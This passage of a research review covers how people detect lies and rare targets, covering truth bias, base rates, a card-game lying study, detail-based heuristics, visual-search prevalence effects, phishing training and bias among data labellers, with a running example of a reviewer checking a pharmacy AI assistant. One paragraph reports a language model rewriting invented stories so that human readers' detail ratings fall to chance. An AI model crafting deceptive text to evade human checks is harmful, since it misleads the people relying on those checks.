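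Street offers two possible explanations for the drift towards belief. One is that liars and honest speakers both try to appear honest, so a longer statement contains more apparently honest behaviour. The other is that raters may gradually rely less on the rate they read and more on their everyday experience, in which most people tell the truth. He also acknowledges that raters might have answered as they thought the experimenter wanted, since the instructions made the purpose fairly obvious. Their answers didn't match the stated percentages closely, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

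The stated rate also affected confidence. The 50% and 80% groups were more confident when they called a statement true than when they called it a lie, but the 20% group showed no clear difference. Participants' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of only .06.

### When other cues are weak

A belief about the base rate should matter most when people can learn little from the statement itself. Street, Bischof and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Inferring Others' Hidden Thoughts* by controlling how much participants could learn from each cue. They told 80 participants that players in an earlier study had a chance to cheat at a trivia game and that all later denied cheating. The researchers had made this study up, which let them set the odds.

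In training, participants learned about four cues, such as a higher-pitched voice, in blocks of 40 trials. On every trial they judged whether a player who showed the cue was lying, and then found out the answer. Depending on the cue, between 20% and 80% of the players who showed it were telling the truth, and a cue at 50% was no help in judging who was lying.

Some participants then read that the game was so difficult that most players must have cheated and lied about it. The others read that it was easy and that most players had told the truth. Neither group saw a percentage. Everyone then judged 80 more players without feedback. When the cue was useless, participants who expected lies called 41% of the denials true, compared with 67% for those who expected honesty. The difference shrank as the cues became more informative. People who expected lies showed a lie bias in these judgments, unlike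 in the final judgments of the holiday experiment.

Street and colleagues measured only bias, as the share of "true" judgments. There were no real speakers, so the experiment can't show whether the context made anyone better at catching liars. The context also changed people's beliefs only moderately. Participants who read about the difficult game estimated that 58.5% of the players had cheated, compared with 44.5% among those who read about the easy one.

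The difference could shrink even if people still use the context when they have a good cue, because the constant that a base rate adds to the log-odds changes a probability most when that probability is near 50%. Suppose one context suggests that 60% of players are honest and the other suggests 40%, which is close to what the researchers' models estimated. With a useless cue, the chance that a player is honest differs by 20 points between the contexts. If the cue indicates honesty and is right 80% of the time, the chances become 86% and 73%, a difference of 13 points.

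Street and colleagues compared a model in which people combine the context with the cue in this way and a model in which they use only the more informative one. The combining model predicted new data slightly better, but the two models fitted individual participants about equally well. Under either model, a pharmacy banner would sway a reviewer most on answers where she has the least other evidence.

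### Default belief or informed guess

Two theories explain truth bias differently. Under Levine's truth-default theory, people presume that others are honest, often without considering the alternative, until something makes them suspicious. This presumption makes communication efficient and is usually correct, but it leaves people open to the occasional lie. Levine (2014) counts a message as deceptive only if it involves intent, awareness or purpose to mislead, though the purpose may be unconscious, so an innocent error counts as an honest message.

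In *ALIED*, Street (2015) proposed adaptive lie detector theory, in which people guess whether a statement is true from the information available. They use good evidence about the statement when they have it, and otherwise rely on what they know about the situation. They usually expect honesty, so they show a truth bias, but they should lean towards "lie" in situations where they expect lying.

The trivia experiment supports Street, because a description of a difficult game was enough to produce a lie bias. A defender of truth-default theory can reply that the experiment didn't test a default. Every participant knew that some players had lied and had to judge each one, and under the theory people can give up the presumption of honesty in such circumstances. The theory is mainly about ordinary listeners who haven't been asked to look for lies. This reply is fair, but it also weakens some of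 the evidence for a default, since the 57% rate of "true" judgments in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis comes from experiments in which people were asked to look for lies.

The holiday experiment is harder for Street to explain. Its raters had weak cues and expected four in five speakers to lie, so his theory seems to predict a lie bias in their final judgments. He could answer that they had two base rates in mind, the stated one for these speakers and a lower rate of lying from daily life, and that they relied more on the second as they listened. That may well be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers must know which context people are using before they can predict their bias.

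Street also tested whether people say "true" mainly because experiments force them to choose, but the results don't settle the matter either. In one experiment in the thesis, 45 raters judged speakers as they talked, and some raters could answer "unsure". Raters who had to choose showed a truth bias (a B″D of 0.35), but those with the extra option didn't show a significant one (0.12). Sensitivity was no better than chance in either group. In another experiment, raters judged each statement after it had ended, and the "unsure" option was associated with a stronger truth bias because people used it in place of "lie".

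*Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews* (Markowitz, Hancock and colleagues, 2023) uses truth-default theory to predict that people who aren't looking for lies will be close to 100% accurate where almost everyone is honest. With Bond and DePaulo's figures, the Park–Levine formula gives at most 61%, but those figures come from people who knew they were judging lies. Someone who never suspects a lie, like the pharmacy reviewer who flags nothing, has an accuracy equal to the share of truths. A banner with an error rate might make such a person start looking for errors, but the experiments described here can't show this because their participants were already judging whether people lied.

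Levine and Street largely agree on how to catch more lies. According to Levine, people in everyday life discover most lies afterwards, from a confession or from evidence that contradicts what the liar said. He reports that hearing someone answer questions makes listeners more likely to believe that person without making them more accurate, but that well-chosen questions can draw out useful information. Street and colleagues recommend giving people more informative cues to improve accuracy.

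### The same rate in two frames

People can be affected by the wording of a stated rate as well as by the number. Helm (2023), in *Adaptive Lie Detection and Perceived Prevalence of False Reports*, studied this with mock jurors. She first asked 200 adults in the UK what percentage of children's allegations of sexual assault are false. The average answer was about 14%, well above the 4–8% that she takes from earlier research. If jurors overestimate how many allegations are false, telling them the lower figure should make them more willing to believe a complainant.

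In her main experiment, 340 people read about a girl who accused her teacher of sexual assault. Beforehand, one group was told that about 4–8% of such allegations are false, and another was told that about 92–96% are true. A control group saw no figure. Everyone rated the accuracy and honesty of the girl and the teacher from 0 to 10, and later estimated how many such allegations are false.

| Information given | Average rating of the complainant | Average rating of the defendant | Average estimate of false allegations |
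|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.89 | 5.04 | 30% |
| "92–96% true" | 6.84 | 4.74 | 14% |
| "4–8% false" | 5.78 | 5.87 | 8% |

Jurors who read the "true" wording favoured the complainant more strongly than the control group did. Those who read the "false" wording rated the complainant and the teacher about equally, mainly because they found the teacher more believable than the control group did. The odds of a guilty verdict were 2.27 times as high with the "true" wording as with no figure. They were somewhat lower with the "false" wording, but not significantly so.

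People who read the "false" wording thus gave the lowest estimates of false allegations but still showed the least relative belief in the complainant. Helm explains this with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people remember exact numbers but base decisions on their gist. The gist of "92–96% true" is that most allegations are true, and that of "4–8% false" is that some are false. In the control group, people who thought false allegations were common also tended to disbelieve the complainant. In the other two groups, the estimates had no significant relation to the ratings.

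The "true" group had 84 members and the "false" group had 127, partly because of a technical error and partly because Helm excluded people who misreported the figure they had just read. The significant results held when she included everyone who had answered the relevant questions. Because the case had no known correct answer, Helm could measure the jurors' bias but not their accuracy.

If Helm's result carries over to the pharmacy, a banner that reads "5% wrong" would make a reviewer more suspicious than one that reads "95% right", though both contain the same information.

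General attitudes to other people may influence judgments less than information about a particular kind of case. In *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments*, Bertram, Lalot and colleagues (2025) examined whether people who are more trusting judge more statements true. Across three studies with 679 participants, they measured participants' willingness to trust others and their belief that others are trustworthy. Participants then judged statements such as "Drinking alcohol decreases core body temperature", chosen because people in a pretest had found them ambiguous.

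In the first study, participants expected on average that 37% of people would lie to them in any given interaction. Those who thought others less trustworthy expected more lies (r = −.58). But neither measure significantly predicted how many statements people called true, whether the statements appeared alone, with social cues or in a courtroom setting, and the statistical evidence favoured no effect. Bertram and colleagues studied bias and didn't measure sensitivity.

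A claim about alcohol and body temperature may have too little to do with whether people are honest. Bertram and colleagues cite earlier research in which trusting people did show more truth bias when they judged possible liars, but were no more accurate. Their own result doesn't show whether stating a base rate for the statements themselves would have had an effect. That rate would have been the same for every statement, unlike the odds in a card game used by Zheng and colleagues, which differ from claim to claim.

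## Experiments on cues that differ from claim to claim

Zheng, Rozenkrantz and Sharot (2024), in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, used an online card game to study how people judge whether others are lying when they can work out the odds of each claim. Two players see the same seven cards, each red or blue, with at least one of each colour. A computer picks a card at random for each player, and both report the colour of their card. If the reports differ, the player who reported blue wins a point and the other loses one. If the reports match, neither player gains or loses.

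Nobody checks the reports, so a player who draws red can gain by reporting blue, but a player who draws blue has no reason to report red. After each round, participants rated the other player's honesty on a six-point scale. The other player's report was a recorded response from an earlier participant, often a different person each time. Participants therefore had no face or voice to judge and couldn't get to know a particular liar, but they could always see the seven cards.

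### Working out the odds of a lie

Suppose that players who draw red report blue 40% of the time. (This figure is an assumption. In the first experiment, participants lied in about 23% of all rounds.) If b of the seven cards are blue, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{lie} \mid \text{blue report}) = \frac{0.4\,(7-b)}{b + 0.4\,(7-b)}$$

When only one card is blue, a player draws it once in seven rounds and reports it honestly. In the other six rounds he draws red, and he lies in 2.4 of them on average. So 71% of blue reports are lies (2.4 of 3.4). When six cards are blue, only about 6% of blue reports are lies (0.4 of 6.4).

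| Blue cards among the seven | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a blue report is a lie | 71% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% | 6% |

The same rule in logarithms separates the odds of the claim from the general level of dishonesty. If L is the share of red draws that players report as blue, then for any blue report

$$\ln(\text{odds of a lie}) = \ln L + \ln\frac{7-b}{b}$$

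L is the same in every round, so it doesn't affect how reports rank by suspicion, just as the pharmacy's stream-wide error rate doesn't. The second term does affect the ranking, because it depends on the cards. Even a participant who has no idea how often people lie can tell that a report of blue is more doubtful when there is one blue card than when there are six.

To see how much the cards could help, suppose the six mixtures are equally common. Players would then tell 84 lies and make 336 honest reports in 420 rounds. Someone who flagged every blue report made with three or fewer blue cards would catch 60 of the lies (71%) and wrongly flag 60 honest reports (18%), which gives a d′ of about 1.5. Someone who ignored the cards and flagged blue reports at random would catch only 24 lies while wrongly flagging the same number of honest reports.

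The pharmacy reviewer could reason the same way about recalls. Suppose that one product in a thousand has been recalled, as before, and that the assistant reports every real recall but also invents one for every 500 products that were not recalled. Two in three of its recall claims would then be false, even though it rarely invents a recall. If it invented storage claims at the same rate, the reviewer would have far less reason to doubt a claim that a tablet keeps at room temperature, because that is true of most tablets.

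### How well people used the cards

Zheng and colleagues ran three experiments. The first showed participants a random selection of earlier reports, and the second fixed the share of lies at half. The third reused the reports from the first but changed how much money participants could win by lying. To measure sensitivity, the researchers counted a report as flagged if it received any of the three "dishonest" ratings. They also fitted a linear model to the true answers to find how best to predict lies from the cues they had chosen to study.

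| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 102 | 108 | 100 |
| Share of reports that were lies | about 25% | 50% | about 25% |
| Lies caught | 44% | 47% | 36% |
| Honest reports called lies | 20% | 21% | 15% |
| Participants' average d′ | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Fitted model's average d′ | 1.44 | 1.56 | 1.70 |

Participants were much more sensitive than the judges in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, where the averages imply a d′ of about 0.2. But the game made the task easier, because players had no reason to report red falsely. And in the first experiment, participants judged about 71% of reports correctly, less than the 75% they would have scored by calling every report honest.

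Participants in the first two experiments also adapted little to the base rate they experienced. The share of lies doubled from about 25% in the first experiment to 50% in the second. Participants received no feedback, and they flagged nearly the same proportion of lies in both experiments and nearly the same proportion of honest reports. Their precision rose from about 42% to 69%, mainly because there were more lies to catch. Zheng and colleagues warn that comparisons between the two experiments are tentative because they ran them at different times.

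### What participants relied on

The researchers measured how strongly each of four cues predicted a participant's suspicion. Two of the cues came from the odds. One was surprise, the share of cards that did not match the reported colour. The other was the same quantity, but positive for blue reports and negative for red ones. The sum of these two cues is zero for every red report, and for blue reports it is larger when there are fewer blue cards, which is roughly the pattern that Bayes' rule requires. The other two cues were whether the participant had lost the round and whether they had just lied.

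| Cue | Participants' weights in the three experiments | Fitted model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Signed surprise | 0.35, 0.35, 0.31 | 0.30, 0.33, 0.31 |
| Plain surprise | 0.20, 0.19, 0.19 | 0.31, 0.35, 0.34 |
| Losing the round | 0.05, 0.05, 0.09 | 0, 0, 0.03 |
| Own lie in that round | 0.04, 0.09, 0.08 | 0, 0, 0 |

Participants gave too little weight only to plain surprise, although the paper's title refers to "under-reliance on statistical cues". For signed surprise, their weights did not differ significantly from the model's. Even for plain surprise, the two confidence intervals overlapped slightly in the first experiment.

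Participants gave too much weight to their own lies. Someone who had just reported a red card as blue was more suspicious of the other player in that round. But the computer picked the two cards independently, so once a participant had looked at the seven cards, her own lie was no evidence of whether the other player had lied. People may rely on their own conduct because it is easier than working out the odds, but this may mislead them even more when they judge machines, which don't necessarily produce falsehoods when a person would.

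The third experiment tested whether lying makes people more suspicious or suspicion makes them lie. Participants read that each point was worth £5 in one block of rounds and £0.01 in the other. They lied more and were more suspicious in the £5 block, although the other players lied equally often in both. Participants' own lying accounted for only about 15% of the rise in suspicion (0.004 of 0.026). They may also have assumed that the other players' points were also worth £5, which would have made more suspicion reasonable.

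Zheng and colleagues conclude that people detect lies poorly partly because they rely on their own behaviour. Their evidence that people do this is stronger than their evidence that it makes people worse at detecting lies. In all three experiments, participants who gave more weight to their own lies had about the same d′ as those who gave less. The fitted model also had an advantage unrelated to self-projection, because the researchers fitted it to the true answers, which participants never saw. And people who rate similar rounds inconsistently will have a lower d′ even if they weigh every cue correctly on average.

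### Why the card game is not a test of base-rate information

The cue in this game is the odds of a particular claim. Zheng and colleagues distinguish it from the base rate of lies, which they describe as another possible source of suspicion. No participant read how often other players lied, so the results can't show what effect that information would have had.

Every participant also saw the cards in every round. Testing whether the odds help would require hiding the cards from a random half of the participants, or calculating the odds for only some of them. Without such a comparison, the experiments did not test the reasonable suggestion that tools which highlight statistical cues could improve scam detection.

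The researchers rely instead on differences between participants. Those whose suspicion followed the two measures of surprise more closely had a higher d′, with standardised coefficients between 0.49 and 0.73. Part of this association is nearly automatic, because the same ratings determine both how closely a person follows a cue and how often they are right. Anyone whose ratings track a cue that predicts lies will therefore tend to score well. For example, participants who gave more weight to losing also had a higher d′ in every experiment, although that cue had no weight in the fitted model in two of them. Losing tends to occur when the other player has reported blue, so it can accompany good judgments without adding any information beyond the cards and the report.

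In *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, Bogaard, Fieweger and colleagues (2026) found another such correlation. Among 246 participants, those with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues were better at recognising truths but not at recognising lies.

Zheng and colleagues did not preregister their experiments, so they could have chosen among analyses after seeing the data. But the main pattern appeared in all three samples, which makes a chance result less likely. It also held when they excluded participants who doubted that the other players were real, who made up 21% of the sample in the third experiment.

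### The speaker's incentive

Experiments on other cues that differ from claim to claim come closer to giving information to some judges and withholding it from others. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) gave people a strong reason to lie or tell the truth, then showed the judges what that reason was.

Thirty-two students named their favourite and least favourite high-school courses, and each had to watch a clock for 15 minutes, which students found boring. An instructor then told each student to describe one of the two courses and explained the consequences. For example, one student could say that she liked her favourite course and watch the clock for another 15 minutes, or say that she disliked it and leave at once with full credit. Half of the students had an incentive to lie and half to tell the truth, and all 32 followed their incentive.

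New groups of students then judged whether the descriptions were lies, with different parts of the recordings:

| What judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speaker only, with sound | 58% |
| Speaker only, silent | 51% |
| Instructions only | 97% in both experiments |
| Instructions, then speaker with sound | 99% |
| Instructions, then speaker without sound | 76% |

A judge who knew the incentive could therefore tell lies from truths almost perfectly without seeing the speaker. Judges did worse when they also saw a silent video of the speaker. They called 29% of honest speakers liars and believed 18% of the liars, which implies that their d′ fell from about 3.9 to 1.5. Bond and colleagues think people find body language so alluring that they give up a perfect cue for it.

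That doesn't explain why accuracy stayed at 99% when the video had sound. One possible reason is that the instructions also revealed whether the course was the speaker's favourite. Judges who heard the description could check it against that fact and confirm that the speaker had followed the incentive. Judges who watched the silent video had to assume that he had, and may have looked to his manner for confirmation.

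The near-perfect scores depend on everyone following the incentive, which Bond and colleagues accept is uncommon outside the laboratory. An incentive is also useless as a cue to deception when honest and dishonest speakers share it. A defendant on trial for murder has a strong reason to deny the crime whether or not he committed it, so that reason doesn't show whether his denial is false. The pharmacy reviewer would learn something from knowing which products the assistant's operator is paid to promote, mainly because that incentive applies to only some answers.

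People don't always use such information when they have it. Bond and colleagues describe experiments by Blair, Levine and Shaw in which judges who received facts about a situation, such as what people normally do in it, were more accurate than judges who did not. But in one of those studies, the facts helped only after the researchers motivated the judges and explained what the facts meant. A single rate for all statements may be even easier to disregard. In an experiment by Schul and colleagues, judges who knew that at most a third of the events would be deceptive were less than 60% accurate, although they would have been at least 67% accurate if they had called everything truthful.

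### Detail as the only cue

Judges who know what to look for can also find a useful cue in the statement itself. People who remember an event can usually describe it in more detail than people who invent one, and liars may avoid details that could expose them. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, asked people to rate how detailed a statement was and ignore everything else.

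Their first study, with 39 students, used a related cue, whether someone could verify the details. Two preregistered follow-ups with 338 people in total compared both cues with unguided judgments of honesty. The gap between ratings of true and false statements, in standard deviations (Cohen's d, a different measure from d′), was 1.11 for detail and 1.05 for verifiability, but only 0.06 for unguided judgment. A further study with German transcripts found gaps of 0.75 for detail and 0.01 for unguided judgment.

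Using one cue isn't enough if the cue is poor. When people rated how often speakers looked away, a popular but unreliable sign of lying, the gap was 0.21, compared with 1.73 for detail. In another study, four interviewers spoke to 44 people and classed a statement as true if they rated its detail at 6 or more out of 10. They correctly classified 91% of the truths and 67% of the lies, which implies a d′ of about 1.8.

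Verschuere and colleagues report accuracies of 65% to 70% for judging written statements by either cue, but they averaged several people's ratings of each statement, so a single reader would probably do less well. Individuals who used detail alone were right 59% of the time in one study and 66% in another. Those who also considered three other cues were right 54% and 59% of the time.

*A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"* (Zickfeld and Elbæk, 2025) reports a replication of this last comparison with 549 people. Those who used detail with an explicit decision rule scored 67%, against 64.2% for those who used several cues. Zickfeld and Elbæk count this as a successful replication, but the advantage had shrunk from seven points to three, and the data were only 1.23 times as likely if the methods differed as if they did not. Without the explicit rule, people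 who used one cue scored 62.4%, slightly below the group with several. These results weaken the claim that one cue is better than many, but they don't test the larger claim that detail is better than intuition, because everyone in the replication had guidance.

Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024) tested that claim in three preregistered studies, reported in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*. In the first, 109 people read or watched statements, and those who used the detail rule were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 52.6% for unguided judges. Seeing the speaker made no clear difference.

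The second study added misleading body language. In the misleading videos, honest speakers looked away most of the time and liars mostly held the interviewer's gaze. In the neutral videos, the two groups looked away about equally. The detail rule raised accuracy from 57.1% to 83.5% with the neutral videos, but only from 56.8% to 59.5% with the misleading ones. Participants' verdicts followed from their detail ratings, as the rule required, 97% of the time, so gaze may have influenced how detailed the statements seemed to them. But detail was also a weaker cue in the misleading videos, where the original interviewers had rated truths only two points more detailed than lies, compared with four points in the neutral videos. This may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

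### When the speaker controls the cue

The advantage of rating detail also depends on the kind of statement. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, tested it on 505 stories about personal experiences, some remembered and some invented. Readers who rated detail could still tell the two apart, with a gap of 0.30, while readers who judged honesty directly could not. The effect was much smaller than in the earlier studies, which mostly concerned alibis and recent errands. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that detail ratings fell to chance once a language model had rewritten the invented stories to seem truthful to human readers.

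A liar can manipulate detail because he supplies it. A player in the card game can't change the seven cards, but he can choose when to lie. *Designing and Detecting Lies by Reasoning About Other Agents* describes senders as estimating how likely a receiver is to detect each possible lie, and receivers as considering whether and how a sender would lie.

In the 420 invented rounds, a careful player could lie about every red card when six cards were blue, but about only one red card in 36 when a single card was blue. If he also adjusted his lying for the mixtures in between, he could keep one blue report in seven a lie whatever the mixture. Knowing the mixture would not help anyone tell his false blue reports from his honest ones, but he would have told only 35 lies instead of 84.

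## Experiments on rare targets and data labelling

Lies made up between a quarter and a half of the reports in the card game, but only one in twenty of the pharmacy assistant's answers is wrong. Targets in visual search experiments appear at rates closer to the assistant's error rate. In a typical experiment, people look through images for a target, such as a knife in an X-rayed bag, and say whether it is there.

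In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for targets in artificial images that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This increase in the miss rate as targets become rarer is called the prevalence effect. Targets can be even rarer outside the laboratory. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

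### Why people miss rare targets

When targets are rare, people could miss more of them because they are worse at telling targets from non-targets (lower sensitivity) or because they demand more evidence before flagging anything (a higher criterion). To separate these explanations, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons between low prevalence (1–30%) and medium prevalence (40–60%) from 29 publications. At low prevalence, the criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher, a very large effect. Sensitivity was only 0.13 lower, which was not significantly different from zero.

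Signal detection theory predicts this. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

People also search less thoroughly when they expect to find nothing. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that no target is present. One leading account therefore has two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs to call something a target and another for how long she searches before giving up. Giving up early should reduce sensitivity, and may do so in some tasks, though the average loss is close to zero. The pharmacy reviewer could lose more sensitivity than people in these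 experiments because she can skip a full check.

People miss some targets because they repeat a response out of habit. Someone who has pressed "no target" fifty times in a row may press it again just as she notices a knife. In simple tasks, people can catch many of these errors if they are allowed to correct their last response. With realistic baggage images, however, allowing corrections doesn't eliminate the effect of target rarity on misses.

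### Which remedies work

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and a larger team tried in 2007. These included having people search in pairs, forcing them to respond more slowly, and mixing common targets with rare ones. Only one remedy increased detection of rare targets. The team interrupted long stretches of rare targets and no feedback with short bursts of common targets and immediate feedback. False alarms also rose, so the bursts seem to have made people more willing to report a target.

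The same remedy has had some success with professionals. In one test, 125 newly trained airport security officers searched simulated bags. In the first three blocks, at most 5% of the bags contained a threat and the officers received no feedback. In the fourth block, half of the bags contained a threat and the officers received full feedback. Caruso and colleagues report that such bursts of frequent threats with feedback lowered people's thresholds for reporting a threat, and that the change persisted when threats became rare again.

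Airports can also raise the base rate that screeners experience during ordinary work by inserting images of fictional threats among the real bags, a practice called threat image projection. CREST's *What improves people's ability to detect rare targets*, a guide from a British centre for research on security threats, says that screeners don't need a constant supply of these images, because short bursts spaced further apart work just as well. But it warns that the inserted threats may not yet look real enough to change how common screeners think threats are.

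The pharmacy could do something similar with gold-standard items, which are answers it already knows to be right or wrong. If it mixed them evenly into a stream of 1,000 answers, it would have to add 900 wrong ones to raise the share of wrong answers from 5% to 50%, which would almost double the reviewer's reading. Even a 20% share would take about 188. The pharmacy would need far fewer if it added them only in occasional bursts. The planted errors would also have to resemble the assistant's own errors, or the reviewer would learn to recognise them.

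Inserted items may not be the best use of a reviewer's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared them with double screening, in which two people examine each case, and found no advantage in sensitivity.

Another remedy is to give searchers false feedback. Schwark and colleagues told people that they had missed targets when they had correctly reported that there were none. People then found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the same kind of deception helped, as did motivation. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward can help too. This fits the formula for the best threshold, where a larger penalty for missing a target offsets a low base rate. Paying reviewers more for catching rare errors, or telling them how harmful those errors are, would follow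 the same logic without the dishonesty. False feedback is also likely to stop working once people discover that it is false.

### Training people to spot phishing

Training people to recognise scam emails can change their threshold without improving their sensitivity. In *Spot the Scam*, Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026) asked 106 younger and 108 older adults to judge 24 emails, half of which were scams. Some participants then read a list of common signs, such as misspellings and urgent demands. Others read the list and had to click on the signs in three real scams. A control group saw the three scams without any guidance. Everyone then judged 24 new emails, again half of them scams.

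Neither kind of training improved sensitivity in either age group, but both made people more inclined to call an email a scam. Alberts and colleagues think this caution may protect people from fraud, and it may, but its downside depends on how common scams are. They did not tell participants the share of scams or vary it, as an experiment on deepfakes has done with the share of fakes.

Suppose training raises the share of scams a person flags from 60% to 75% without changing her ability to tell scams from honest emails. The share of honest emails she flags then rises from 10% to about 19%. In a test where half of the emails are scams, her accuracy improves from 75% to 78%. In an inbox of 1,000 emails with 10 scams, she catches one or two more scams and wrongly flags about 94 more honest emails. Tests with an even split therefore understate how many more honest emails she would wrongly flag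 for each extra scam she catches in most inboxes.

### When people widen a category

People sometimes become less strict as targets become rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students a series of 1,000 dots on a continuum from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end. For some students, that share then fell in stages to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while students who saw an unchanging mixture did not.

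The same thing happened with more complex categories. When threatening faces became rare, people judged more of the neutral ones threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, people acting as an ethics board rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In a study where blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

Levari and colleagues also tried to prevent the category "blue" from widening. They told 39 students in advance whether blue dots would become less common or stay equally common. In another study, with 91 students, they asked some to judge a dot the same way if they saw it again, and offered some of those a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. The category still widened each time. The warning in the first study was a rudimentary form of stated base rate, since it gave the direction of the change but no figure. However,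 everyone who saw fewer blue dots in that study had received the warning, so the study can't show whether the warning reduced the widening.

A similar drift could affect a reviewer who looks for misleading answers, because "misleading" has no sharp boundary. If the assistant improved and plainly misleading answers became rare, she might start to flag answers with a slightly one-sided emphasis. The number of flags would then understate the improvement, but she would miss fewer of the doubtful cases.

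### Why feedback matters

The two effects are opposites, and *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that feedback determines which one appears. The experiment again used purple and blue dots. The analysis covered 51 people, who each completed the series once with feedback after each answer and once without it. Both times, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end, compared with 10% of the next 400.

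With feedback, people called fewer dots blue when blue was rare, which is the usual prevalence effect. Without feedback, they called more dots blue when blue was rare. Sensitivity hardly changed in either case. A second experiment replaced the dots with shapes that ranged from rounded to bumpy. The prevalence effect appeared again with feedback. The opposite effect appeared without feedback, but only among people who did the series without feedback first. Those who had just received feedback kept the strict threshold they had learned.

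Lyu and colleagues suggest that people can monitor how often they give each answer and, only if they get feedback, how often they are wrong. A person who notices that she hardly ever says "blue" any more may suspect that she has become too strict and try to correct for it. With feedback, she can also respond to her errors. When blue dots are rare, most of the dots she could misjudge are not blue, so a larger share of her errors are false alarms, and she responds by calling fewer dots blue.

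A small change in threshold doesn't explain everything in the data. It shouldn't affect responses to the clearest examples, but people sometimes failed to flag even those when targets were rare. They also answered slightly faster. In the second experiment, d′ fell from about 2.6 to 2.3 in the group with feedback and from 2.5 to 2.3 in the group without it. Some people may have looked less carefully.

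In more realistic tasks, the prevalence effect seems to weaken or disappear without feedback, but it doesn't clearly reverse. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found the prevalence effect with feedback and only a weak, non-significant reversal without it. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* compared experts with novices. According to Caruso and colleagues' summary, both groups became stricter when cancerous cells were rare and they received feedback, but neither changed significantly without feedback. Fingerprint examiners show the same pattern.

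Across the visual search studies in the meta-analysis, feedback after every item was associated with a criterion shift about one standard deviation larger than with no feedback. Summaries at the end of a block had no reliable effect, but all six estimates of that effect came from a single publication. A monthly report on the reviewer's mistakes might therefore affect her less than immediate correction would, but this evidence is too thin to rely on.

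*When experience does not promote expertise* examined security professionals who checked for rare fake IDs and concluded that feedback did not solve the problem of missed fakes. The bursts also depended on feedback, but they succeeded because feedback teaches people how common targets are. People learn during a burst that targets are common and flag more afterwards, whereas feedback in an ordinary stream teaches them that targets are rare.

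A banner that reads "5% wrong" gives the reviewer the same discouraging lesson without any feedback, but she may not learn it in the same way. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations from experience affect visual search differently than expectations from instructions.

### Labellers who knew the rate

Companies that train AI systems to detect fraud, defects or tumours often pay people to label the training examples. The labellers face a version of the reviewer's task, and a system trained on their labels may learn their mistakes. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in two studies in which people classified images of white blood cells as blasts (cancerous) or non-blasts.

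Study 1 reanalyses two earlier experiments with university students. In one, 39 students judged blocks of images in which 25%, 50% or 75% were blasts. In the other, 57 students began with two blocks at 50% and then judged twelve blocks at either 10% or 90%. Before each block, the students read what share of its images were blasts. They received feedback during practice but not during the main experiment.

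Students missed more blast cells when these cells were rarer and raised more false alarms when they were more common. At 10% prevalence, students missed 51.1% of the blasts even though they knew the correct base rate.

A common safeguard is to collect several labels for each image and take the majority. Let p be the chance that a labeller recognises a blast, and suppose that three labellers with the same p judge it independently. The majority is right if all three recognise it or if exactly two do, which can happen in three ways:

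$$P(\text{majority right}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If each labeller misses 30% of blasts, p is 0.7 and the majority of three labellers misses only 21.6%. But if each misses 51.1%, p is 0.489 and the majority misses 51.6%. With seven labellers, it would miss about 52.4%. Whenever p is below one half, the majority does worse than a single labeller, and adding labellers makes it worse still.

Epping and colleagues found this pattern when they drew random groups of one, three, five and seven judgments for each image. Larger groups missed more blasts at 10% prevalence and raised more false alarms at 90%, but made fewer errors of both kinds in nearly every other condition. They attribute the failure of larger groups partly to rarity biasing all labellers in the same direction, so that their errors are no longer independent. The formula shows that voting can fail even when errors are independent, if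 each labeller is more likely than not to miss the target.

The study can't show what effect the stated rate had. Every student read the rate and saw blocks that matched it, so no group saw the same images without being told. The students might have missed more or fewer blasts if they hadn't known the rate. The results show only that knowing it didn't prevent a very high miss rate.

The statement may have made matters worse. In the blast-cell study with experts and novices, people who received no feedback didn't become significantly stricter when blasts were rare. The students in Study 1 also received no feedback during the main task, but they had read the rate, and they did become stricter. Perhaps reading the rate taught them that blasts were rare, as feedback would have. The two studies may differ in other ways that matter, so an experiment could test this by showing the rate to a random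 half of the labellers.

### Changing the feedback

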